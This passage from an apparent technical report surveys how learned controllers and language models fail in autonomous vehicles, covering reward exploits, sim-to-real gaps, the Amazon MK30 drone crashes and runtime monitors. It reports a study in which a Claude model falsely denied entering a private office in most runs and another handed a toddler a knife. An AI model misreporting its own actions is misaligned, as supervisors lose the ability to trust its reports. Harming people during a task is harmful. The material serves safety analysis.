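Rewards in real projects have omissions too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) trained a small boat to collect floating waste. The five terms in their reward cover approaching the target, heading towards it, saving energy, saving time and arriving, but not avoiding collisions. The policy also receives no information about obstacles. The team deliberately kept the environment free of obstacles to study the capture task alone, and names obstacle avoidance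 as future work. Without it, the policy would steer towards a plastic bottle even if a swimmer were in the way.

### Rewards earned in an unintended way

A policy can also score well without doing the task. Suppose the pipeline vehicle's engineers reward picture quality per second instead of per metre, so that r = k − 0.2. A vehicle that hovers half a metre from the pipe then receives a reward of 0.58 every second until its battery runs out, and moving along the pipe would not increase that reward.

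Batista and colleagues balanced their reward so that it stays negative until the boat reaches its target, so waiting always lowers the total reward. In training, they also required the boat to come within 0.1 m of the waste, although 0.3 m is close enough to catch it. Even so, they report that unsuitable reward settings or simulator errors often led to unexpected behaviour during development.

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), researchers trained a policy for a soft robotic fish in a low-fidelity simulator that does not track how earlier movements have stirred the water. Without constraints, the policy exploited a rapid flutter of very small movements, which scores well in such a simulator. The researchers then restricted the policy to swimming motions within the range they had measured on the real fish. A single restricted policy reached fixed targets and followed a moving one in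 an outdoor pool without retraining, though the fish lost some agility.

An exploit of this kind produces a high score, so engineers cannot detect it from the score alone. They have to watch what the simulated vehicle does, and preferably compare its behaviour with the real vehicle's.

### Unsafe trial and error

A policy trained by reinforcement learning takes bad actions before it learns to avoid them. Swift's policy was trained for 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes, on 100 simulated drones at once. If each step had lasted a fiftieth of a second, the same training on one real drone would have taken 23 days of continuous flight and caused many crashes.

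Kaufmann and colleagues therefore did the trial and error in simulation and used only about 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator. Batista and colleagues trained their policy in about ten minutes with 2,048 simulated boats. Neither policy kept learning during the real runs. If a vehicle kept learning offshore, it would make some of its mistakes beside a real pipeline.

Language models can learn from trial and error without any change to the network, by reading the results of earlier attempts. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum. Most older and newer models did about equally well on the first attempt, although Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, with many robust first attempts at the pendulum. The newer models improved much more on later attempts, when they could revise their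 strategy. A score based on repeated attempts can therefore overstate how well a model would do on a mission that allows only one.

### Goals that hold only in training

Two different goals can lead to the same actions throughout training. If every simulated pipeline lies in a trench, a policy that follows trenches receives as much reward as one that follows pipes. The engineers cannot tell the two policies apart until a real pipe leaves its trench and the vehicle keeps following the empty trench. Its steering would look normal, so a runtime check for erratic movement would not catch the error.

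The nearest experimental example concerns vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven features of simulated robot-arm tasks, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes reduced success rates from 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. Changes to the instruction had little effect, however, and further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore instructions completely, probably because the scene alone was usually enough to identify the task in training. An operator might not notice this fault until they asked the robot to do something unusual for the scene.

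At least one newer system does use its instructions, but evidently does not interpret them reliably. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot-control systems in simulation. One of them, FastWAM, succeeded in 97% of the standard tasks but only 67% of those with altered instructions. If FastWAM ignored its instructions, changing their wording would not have lowered its success rate.

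### Racing drones on a changed track

Swift's designers fitted their simulator to data from the racetrack, and the human pilots had a week to practise there, so both sides had prepared for that particular track. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the human champions easily outperformed the autonomous drones on a slightly different track, because the drones' training did not carry over to the new layout.

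The size of this effect is unclear because the National Academies give no lap times and do not describe the change. They cite *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), which describes an earlier contest in which a learned drone outraced the same three champions. That drone received near-perfect position data from an external motion-capture system, which Swift did not have. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in Swift, whose vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training. A change of lighting can make the system fail, whereas human pilots cope with such changes.

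Drones that use machine learning do not always fail when a track changes. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) tested a drone on a track whose gates were moved by hand during the flight. The drone crashed no more often than it had with fixed gates, while the human pilot did slightly worse. On the fixed track, though, the drone was slower than both human pilots in the test. It was trained with domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary the simulator's properties so that the policy cannot rely on any one setting. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a newer system that beat human pilots and was trained with especially strong randomisation of the drone's own properties. This made it robust to differences between drones, but not necessarily to a new track.

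### The gap between simulator and vehicle

A simulator can misrepresent the vehicle even if the surroundings are as expected. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how far Swift's real motion and position estimates departed from the simulated ones, added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. They also compared the resulting policy with three other methods in simulation. All four completed the track under ideal conditions, but the other three did not finish a lap once the team added realistic flight dynamics or sensor errors. One of the three used domain randomisation. Another used conventional control along a precomputed path, so the problem is not confined to learned policies.

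The gap between simulation and reality is harder to close under water because fluid forces are difficult to model and real trials are expensive. *Learning to Dock* (2025), a simulation study of underwater docking, points out that operators often attach different cameras and sensors to the same vehicle. A policy trained on the bare vehicle may then steer one with a different weight and drag.

Batista and colleagues tested this kind of change outdoors with a 36 kg boat that is 1.35 m long. During training they varied the boat's drag, centre of mass and thruster strength, the last by up to 50%. In the field they fixed a 4 kg weight to its right side and attached a net of partly filled water bottles off-centre behind it. They compared the learned policy with conventional model predictive control.

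| | Learned policy, normal | Learned policy, disturbed | Model predictive control, normal | Model predictive control, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per metre to target | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Extra distance travelled (m) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Thruster use per metre (relative units) | 28.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 36.5 |

The learned policy was faster than the conventional controller and took a straighter path in both conditions. Its path became straighter with the added load, because the drag slowed the boat and gave it time to turn towards the target earlier. However, the load increased its thruster use by 27%, compared with 9% for the conventional controller. On a long mission, a policy that compensates so actively for an unexpected load could drain the battery sooner than planned.

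The policy failed at one manoeuvre, turning on the spot to reach a target that was close by but well off to one side. It overshot much more often in the field than in simulation. The researchers could hear the propellers responding late to manual commands, so they measured the signals with an oscilloscope. The boat's microcontroller limited how fast a command could change, and going from full reverse to full forward took about two seconds. A boat turning at 30 degrees a second would turn roughly another 30 degrees before its thrusters began to slow the turn. The simulator did not include this delay, and training had randomised the thrusters' strength but not their lag. The conventional controller avoided the problem by turning more slowly or reversing towards the target.

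Other field trials have gone well. In *How To Train Your HERON* (2021), researchers greatly increased a boat's drag by fitting it with a swimming board and a fin set across its path. Over 2.2 km the learned policy kept a similar distance from the shore and never needed assistance, although the boat was much slower. *EasyUUV* (2025) reports that a learned controller held an underwater vehicle's orientation steady in a tank and then in waves at sea, without retraining. *AquaOrbit* (2026) lists other learned controllers that researchers have transferred to real underwater vehicles. These trials show that the gap can be small for a well-defined task such as holding a course, but they were short and could easily have missed a rare failure.

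### Language models as robot planners and controllers

General-purpose language models, though not designed for robots, have recently become some of the best robot controllers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them above every dedicated robot-control system. In the three months to November 2026, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

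Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

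Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor line. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package that it was supposed to leave alone. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Some success conditions also cover side effects. For example, a robot that pours water through a coffee dripper fails if it spills more than 5%.

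Speed limits what a language model can control directly. Berman and colleagues calculate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested in July 2026 produced fewer than one. The team therefore paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. When the models controlled a robot arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of tasks. They did much better when they supervised a pretrained policy that handled the movements, but the combination did worse overall than the policy alone. A slow underwater vehicle would allow more time for each decision, but its basic stabilisation would still need a faster controller.

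Robot-control systems that do well on familiar tasks can fail much more often when conditions change. The six systems that Wang and colleagues tested had average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1% on the standard tasks. When the researchers altered the camera, the robot, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects, the averages fell to between about 71% and 85%. Changed lighting had little effect, but with a different camera position one system, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, succeeded only 40% of the time. A new model design may fix this weakness. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered an existing model's success rate by 16 percentage points, but a newly designed model's by only 0.8. Both sets of results come from simulation.

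*OceanGym* (Xue, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on underwater tasks, including inspecting an oil pipe. Every 30 seconds, the model chose a direction and distance for a simulated vehicle. It earned full marks for coming within 30 m of each target and none if it stayed more than 100 m away. On the pipe task, the best model scored 38 out of 100 in shallow water and 33 in deep, dark water, while people steering by keyboard scored 100 and 78. The models often failed because they misread images or forgot where the vehicle had already been. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

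A model that behaves safely in conversation may behave less safely when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with control of a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always safe and honest. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and the researchers found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not represent ordinary use. For remote operations, the false denials are more worrying, because a supervisor on shore often has little evidence of what a vehicle did besides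 its own report.

### Failures outside simulation

Of the five types of failure, the gap between simulator and vehicle has the clearest field evidence, which comes from the turns that Batista's boat overshot. Swift's collisions with opponents involved real drones but happened on a purpose-built track. The robotic fish's flutter, the ignored instructions and the language models' unsafe actions occurred in simulation. The racing and boat teams avoided unsafe exploration on real vehicles by training in simulators, so their experiments can't be used to estimate the damage it would cause.

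All of this evidence comes from research trials, which cannot show how often such failures happen in commercial work. *Machine Learning-Aided Operations and Communications of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kurunathan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that researchers had made little effort to quantify the reliability of learned components in drones. Some remote operations already use language models for planning. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars, where a radio signal takes minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth can correct a wrong turn in time.

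## How one wrong output becomes an accident

A wrong output does no harm until something acts on it. Suppose a delivery drone hovers 66 metres above the ground and its altitude sensor returns a distance of zero. The drone combines its readings in a Kalman filter, like the underwater vehicles described earlier. The filter predicts an altitude x of 66 metres with a variance P of 1. Its designers assumed that the sensor is accurate to about 10 cm, so R is 0.01. With these invented values, the filter computes

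K = 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99 and x_new ≈ 66 + 0.99 × (0 − 66) ≈ 0.7 metres.

It also reduces the variance to (1 − K)P, or about 0.01. The new estimate is wrong by 65 metres, but its stated uncertainty is only about 10 cm. Many filters therefore reject any reading that is too far from the prediction, here more than about 3 metres. This stops a sudden jump to zero but not a reading that sinks gradually. And if the prediction is wrong, the filter may reject correct readings.

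The planning software receives only the estimate. It might apply a rule that a descending drone below 1 metre has landed, which reduces the estimate to a yes or a no. (Aubard and colleagues reduced their network's report in the same way, to pipe lost or not lost.) Every part except the sensor is working as specified when a "yes" switches the drone from landing mode to landed mode, in which the controller stops the motors.

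Stopping the motors is harmless on the ground. At 66 metres, ignoring air resistance, the drone hits the ground 3.7 seconds later at about 130 km/h, so a remote operator has no time to intervene. Because the two possible mistakes have such different costs, the software should need much more evidence to stop the motors than to keep them running. If p is the probability that the drone is still in the air, stopping makes sense only when

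p × (cost of a crash) < (1 − p) × (cost of waiting).

If a crash costs $100,000 and running the motors for a few more seconds costs $1, a drone should shut off its motors only when the probability that it is still airborne is below about 1 in 100,000. One altitude sensor can hardly justify that much confidence, which is a good reason to add a second one that works differently. The same reasoning applies before an underwater vehicle drops its ballast or deletes images to save space.

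Some accidents involve no change of mode. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter damaged its rotor blades at the end of its 72nd flight on Mars, in January 2024. According to GPS Daily's *NASA performs first aircraft accident investigation on another world* (2024), the helicopter most likely touched down with too much horizontal speed and hit a sand ripple hard, which made it pitch and roll. A helicopter can correct its horizontal speed only while it is in the air.

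### Errors that stay silent

A missed crack has no such immediate effect. The inspection vehicle continues along the pipe, the survey report lists the stretch as intact, and the maintenance team plans its next visit accordingly. The error does no damage until the crack grows through the wall, which may take years. That is ample time to correct the mistake, but nobody has a reason to look again before the next inspection, and the same detector may then miss the crack again.

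Accident records are therefore biased towards errors that act at once, which can dominate the records even if silent errors are more common. A crashed drone leaves wreckage, a flight log and an exact time, but the only trace of a missed crack is one unremarkable image among hundreds of thousands, if the operator keeps the images at all.

An error can also have no effect for a while and then suddenly cause harm. For example, an underwater vehicle's position estimate can drift harmlessly for hours, then cause a collision when the vehicle has to pass between the legs of a platform.

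### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

One of the best-documented errors that acted at once destroyed two of Amazon's delivery drones. The MK30 weighs about 83 pounds (38 kg), takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its parcel from about 13 feet. It takes off, flies and lands autonomously. On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing a software update at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reconstructed the events from documents of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries its account:

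1. The update had made the drones' lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light, more susceptible to confusion by rain.
2. Shortly before 10 a.m., in light rain, the first drone dropped its parcel at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began its landing sequence.
3. The lidar gave false readings, and the software registered a touchdown while the drone was 217 feet (66 metres) up.
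4. The software cut power to all six propellers, and the fall destroyed the drone.
5. Four minutes later, a second drone cut its power 183 feet (56 metres) above the taxiway.

According to DroneDJ (2025), the NTSB said that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" because of an incorrect altitude reading. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the drones, lists the formal finding of probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power.

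This finding does not mention rain. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Perhaps the weather station missed a light shower, or something else triggered the false readings. Both accounts attribute the accident to the software update, so the role of rain is less certain than that of the update.

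#### The missing landing switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a second way to detect the ground, a pair of metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, that were pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected the ground. If the lidar alone had wrongly detected the ground, the motors would have kept running.

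Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon's reason for removing them is unclear. Engineers often remove parts to reduce cost and weight, and one source pointed out that the MK30, unlike the MK27, was not meant to land in customers' gardens.

Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors and met the requirements of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

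A different design would not necessarily have prevented the accident, as Kudrna says, because squat switches can fail too, for instance if mud holds both of them in. But Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which is the same principle as the MK27's vote. An FAA document on the MK30's noise mentions redundancy in the drone's camera and avionics system. Such redundancy protects against a disturbance like rain only if rain does not affect the backup in the same way.

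In January 2025 Amazon paused drone deliveries in Texas and Arizona to upgrade the software. *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service* (Daleo) reports that the company denied the crashes were the "primary reason". Amazon said that dust in the Phoenix area could, in extremely rare cases, lead to inaccurate altitude data. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. If Amazon's explanation is right, the altitude measurement had a second weakness, which strengthens the case for an independent check.

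### Common-cause failure

Two crashes four minutes apart are unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if every test flight had a 1% chance of crashing, two independent flights would both crash in only one of 10,000 pairs. The two drones had the same design, new software and weather, so whatever brought down the first was likely to bring down the second. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards or vehicles fail together because they share a weakness.

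Repeated looks at the same hazard can fail together too. Suppose that a detector misses a crack 3% of the time and that the vehicle photographs the crack five times. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.03^5, or about 2 in 100 million. Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects all five pictures, such as silt lying over the crack. A simple model, known as the beta-factor model, splits the miss rate q into a shared part βq and an independent part (1 − β)q. For two or more looks, n, the chance of missing the crack every time is then roughly

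βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

With q = 0.03, β = 0.1 and n = 5, this gives 0.003 + 0.027^5, or about 3 in 1,000. That is more than 100,000 times the probability if the misses were independent.

| Number of looks | Cracks missed every time, per million, if misses are independent | Cracks missed every time, per million, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 900 | about 3,700 |
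| 3 | 27 | about 3,020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | about 3,000 |

After the third look, more pictures hardly help, because misses with a shared cause remain at 3,000 per million. Halving those misses, perhaps by adding a sonar that can detect what the camera cannot, would halve the total. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and measuring the real share requires data on failures that happened together. But even if only 1% of misses shared a cause, the detector would still miss about 300 cracks per million after five looks.

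A weakness shared across a fleet doesn't necessarily change the average number of losses, but it makes them happen together. If each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of crashing on a given day, the operator loses one a day on average. Losing more than five in a day is very rare if the crashes are independent, but if a single shared fault causes them all, the operator loses the whole fleet on one day in 100 and nothing on the other 99.

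Trying new software on a few vehicles first limits this risk. The December crashes happened at a closed range, and Amazon lost two drones to the update instead of many. But a trial can only reveal faults that its conditions trigger. Amazon discovered the problem with dust after it began flying in the Arizona desert.

### Attributing an accident to machine learning

An accident is evidence about machine learning only if a learned component was one of its causes, meaning that the accident would not have happened if the component had given the right output and everything else had stayed the same. Investigators with the flight data can establish this far more reliably than a journalist or the compiler of a database. An operator also has the data, but has an interest in the result.

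Investigators can replay a flight to check whether a wrong output caused the accident. They run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software to see whether the learned component's output was wrong. They then replace it with the correct output and simulate the rest of the flight. This requires the recordings, the exact network and a good simulator, and often only the operator has all three.

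The NTSB traced the December crashes to a wrong altitude indication after a software update. A lidar can calculate distance from the travel time of light without machine learning, although a learned program could then process the readings. Kudrna declined to describe how the MK30's altitude-sensing systems work, and the published findings do not show whether a learned component was involved. The crashes are therefore good evidence of how a wrong estimate leads to an accident, but not of how learned components fail.

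*Amazon Drone Incident*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction". The entry justifies this by describing the drones as autonomous AI systems that rely on sensor inputs and software for real-time decisions. By that standard, almost any malfunction of an autonomous drone is an AI malfunction, whichever part failed. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and as not representing its official views. The "AI malfunction" label can be useful for counting accidents that involve autonomous machines, but an estimate of how often machine learning fails would include many other kinds of failure if it relied on that label.

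A crash of Pyka's Pelican Cargo, an uncrewed cargo plane, is much easier to classify. The plane's wing hit a tree during the descent. NTSB Reports (2026), an independent site that republishes the board's records, lists the probable cause as an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission plan. The planners had missed a tree about 15 feet taller than those around it. The plane had no sensors for detecting obstacles, so the crash can't be blamed on a learned detector. According to the record, such equipment could have detected the danger and aborted the landing. A lack of automation can therefore also contribute to an accident.

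### The crane and cable strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 1 October 2025 two MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The times in the table come from the NTSB's accounts of the two drones in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from the drones' base. |
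| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction. |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane. |
| 09:49 | The first drone, flying at about 200 feet as planned, hits the boom. |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the base. |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the boom. |
| About midday | The next rooftop scan is due. |

The morning scan was out of date by 08:00, but this did no harm until a drone reached the crane almost two hours later. The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. Both drones relied on the same outdated scan, so the crashes were a common-cause failure even if the drones' software worked perfectly. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' group, argued that the two crashes seemed to indicate a systemic problem.

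It is less clear why the drones did not avoid the crane on their own. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) notes that Amazon designed the MK30 to detect and avoid obstacles, and suggests that either the onboard system failed or the flight planning had gaps. Amazon introduced extra visual inspections to look for cranes. Its internal review found no system faults, according to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

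The NTSB's accounts of the strikes give the drones' routes, times and altitudes, but not what their cameras recorded or what their detection software reported. The accounts therefore don't show whether a learned detector missed the boom in clear images, or whether the design was at fault because the drones' sensors could not pick up the boom in time. By August 2026 the board had not published a probable cause.

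Two other MK30s hit cables while climbing away from deliveries. The one in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable on 18 November 2025, then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone scans for a clear spot to land. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes Amazon's test of this function in Oregon in February 2025. Employees put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30, and the test ended in a collision that caused substantial damage.

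In the other cable strike, on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, the drone hit a fibre-optic cable, crashed onto a neighbour's garage and became entangled in power lines (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). A resident said that the cable had knocked off one of the drone's propellers.

Thin cables are hard for a camera to detect. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 20 metres at the cable's distance, a cable 1 cm thick is only half a pixel wide. This could explain the strikes, but so could a sensor that does not cover the space above the drone. It is unclear from the published accounts which was the cause.

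In February 2026 an MK30 also crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon was still investigating the cause when AVweb published *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026). OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) already classed the crash as an AI incident because the drone performs autonomous delivery tasks.

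| Accident | Was a learned component in the causal chain? | Who established the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Two MK30s lose power, December 2024 | Not shown | NTSB |
| Two MK30s hit a crane, October 2025 | Unknown | No published finding |
| MK30 clips a cable in Waco, November 2025 | Unknown | No published finding |
| MK30 hits a building in Richardson, February 2026 | Unknown | No published finding |
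| MK30 hits a cable in Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Unknown | No published finding |
| Pelican Cargo hits a tree | No | NTSB |

### Gaps in the public record

Some accidents never receive a full investigation. The NTSB classed the Waco strike as a "non-action event" and left it to the FAA. The NTSB had not opened a formal investigation into the Richardson crash either, according to AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building*. Gil reported on 25 November that the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate the Michigan crash, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both the NTSB and the FAA as investigating it.

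Published accounts also differ on basic facts. The OECD's entry on Richardson mentions a small grass fire, but AVweb reports that officials found no fire. The NTSB's accounts of the crane strikes list no injuries, while Particle.news cites local reports that one person was treated for smoke inhalation.

The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, handles this uncertainty better than the OECD's monitor because readers can see at once how strong the evidence is. It marks the Michigan case as established by press reporting, with no linked document from a regulator or court.

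Accident counts need to be compared with the number of flights. Amazon told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. Gil lists two crashes that year, which would be roughly 2 to 10 per million deliveries. The true rate may be higher because the list covers only incidents that drew public attention.

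## Monitors, fallback modes and remote operators

Software on the vehicle can prevent harm from a wrong output by rejecting it and switching to a safer mode, or a person on shore can take over in time. Both depend on information about the situation, which often comes from the same sensors whose data led to the wrong output.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor separately checks a component during operation and can reject its output. For conventional software, engineers write the check as a rule about quantities they can measure, such as a requirement that the vehicle stay at least 2 metres above the seabed. Such a rule is much harder to write for a network that interprets images, because nobody can specify in pixels what a crack looks like. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this an open challenge and proposes a way to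 write rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts images. It also warns that two embeddings can be close together even when the monitor should treat them differently.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. The pipeline examples in the table are illustrative.

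| Monitor | What it checks | Pipeline example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the stated operating conditions hold | Visibility has fallen below the specified 3 metres | Errors in permitted conditions |
| Out of distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | The pipe has a kind of growth that no training image showed | Errors on familiar-looking images |
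| Out of model scope | Whether the network is likely to be wrong on this input | The reported pipe disappears for one frame and then returns | Errors that stay the same from frame to frame |

#### Unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

An out-of-distribution monitor needs a measure of how unusual an input is. A simple one takes n numbers z_1 to z_n that the network computes from an image, and compares each with its average μ and standard deviation s over the training images:

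D² = ((z_1 − μ_1)/s_1)² + … + ((z_n − μ_n)/s_n)².

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. Engineers might set the threshold so that D exceeds it for only 1% of training images. A widely used version of D, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between the numbers. Other monitors use a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

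However, a network can cope with some unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. A cloud of silt can raise D sharply while the pipe remains easy to see, and a hairline crack may hardly change D. Dario and colleagues cite research by Guerin and others which concluded that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may not have learned the sign from so few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign with adequate data because of how the engineers set up the training. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data may then raise no alarm, since the data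 contain the sign.

A confidence threshold needs less computation, because the network already produces the confidence score. The monitor rejects any output whose confidence is below, say, 90%. But as the softmax example showed, confidence can stay high when the image shows only silt. A threshold on reported damage also cannot catch missed damage, because the detector reports no object and so gives no confidence to check. Dario and colleagues mention a monitor by Rahman and others that looks for traffic signs a detector has missed. But most out-of-distribution monitors were designed for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and very few for detectors, which must also find the object.

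#### Cross-checks between sensors

Two sensors that measure the same quantity can check each other. If their readings are a and b, with standard errors σ_a and σ_b, a monitor can raise an alarm when

|a − b| > 3 √(σ_a² + σ_b²).

If the drone whose lidar gave a height of zero at 66 metres also had a pressure sensor accurate to 2 metres, the 66-metre difference would have triggered the alarm at once. With a lidar error of 0.1 metres, the alarm limit is about 6 metres. The alarm would not have shown which sensor was wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, as on Amazon's older MK27, provided that the three do not share a weakness.

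Cross-checks are less useful for interpreting images. A sonar can confirm that a pipe is present but not that a brown patch on it is rust. Dario and colleagues note that for complex vision tasks, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network that could be used to check its result. A second network trained on the same pictures is a poor check because it is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

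#### A verified controller in reserve

When the learned component is a controller, engineers can let it steer for as long as a simpler controller could still rescue the vehicle. This arrangement is known as a Simplex architecture. Engineers first work out the set R of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. Before each command, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to. The switching rule is:

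- if the predicted state lies in R, carry out the learned controller's command;
- otherwise, hand control to the simple controller.

The vehicle starts in the set R. A command from the learned controller goes through only if it keeps the vehicle in R, and the simple controller keeps the vehicle there by design, so the vehicle never leaves R. This holds however badly the learned controller behaves, so engineers have to verify only the simple controller, R and the switch.

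For an underwater vehicle approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might apply full reverse thrust. Let the vehicle's speed be v, its deceleration a, the time between checks τ and the safety margin m. The learned controller may continue only while the distance to the obstacle exceeds

vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

The limit is 14.75 metres for a speed of 1.5 m/s, a deceleration of 0.1 m/s², one check per second and a margin of 2 metres. The monitor should hand control back only at a somewhat greater distance, perhaps 20 metres, because otherwise the two controllers may alternate every second.

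The guarantee depends on how accurately the vehicle is modelled. The boat that Batista and colleagues tested needed about two seconds to reverse its thrusters fully, and their simulator did not include this delay. An unmodelled delay of that length here would increase the stopping distance by as much as 3 metres and use up the whole margin. The rule also assumes that the measured distance to the obstacle is right. If that distance comes from a network that has not detected the obstacle, the monitor will classify the vehicle as safe until impact. A verified controller therefore protects against steering errors much better than against perception errors.

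### Three monitors for an emergency landing

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tests monitors on a task where a wrong output could kill someone. A drone about 50 metres above a city has a fault and must choose a place to land. A network labels every pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree, person and so on. The software then looks for spots with no road, car or building nearby, and ranks them. A monitor checks the spots in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

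The team compared three monitoring methods:

- **Close-up:** The network normally works on a shrunken image, because the full image takes about a minute to process. This monitor runs the same network again at full resolution, but only on the area around the proposed spot.
- **Risk hierarchy:** If the network is unsure between two labels, the monitor considers whether the difference matters. Confusion between a tree and a person is acceptable, since the drone lands by parachute, but confusion between a tree and a road is not.
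- **Repeated runs:** The monitor runs the network ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

The risk hierarchy and the repeated runs were added to the close-up check. The test used 70 correctly labelled images, first unaltered and then with five artificial disturbances, including fog and motion blur. To measure the benefit for the whole system, the team gave each landing spot a hazard score. A spot containing any road, car or building scored 1, and the others scored between 0 and 0.5. The last column of the table shows how much the monitor reduced this score on average.

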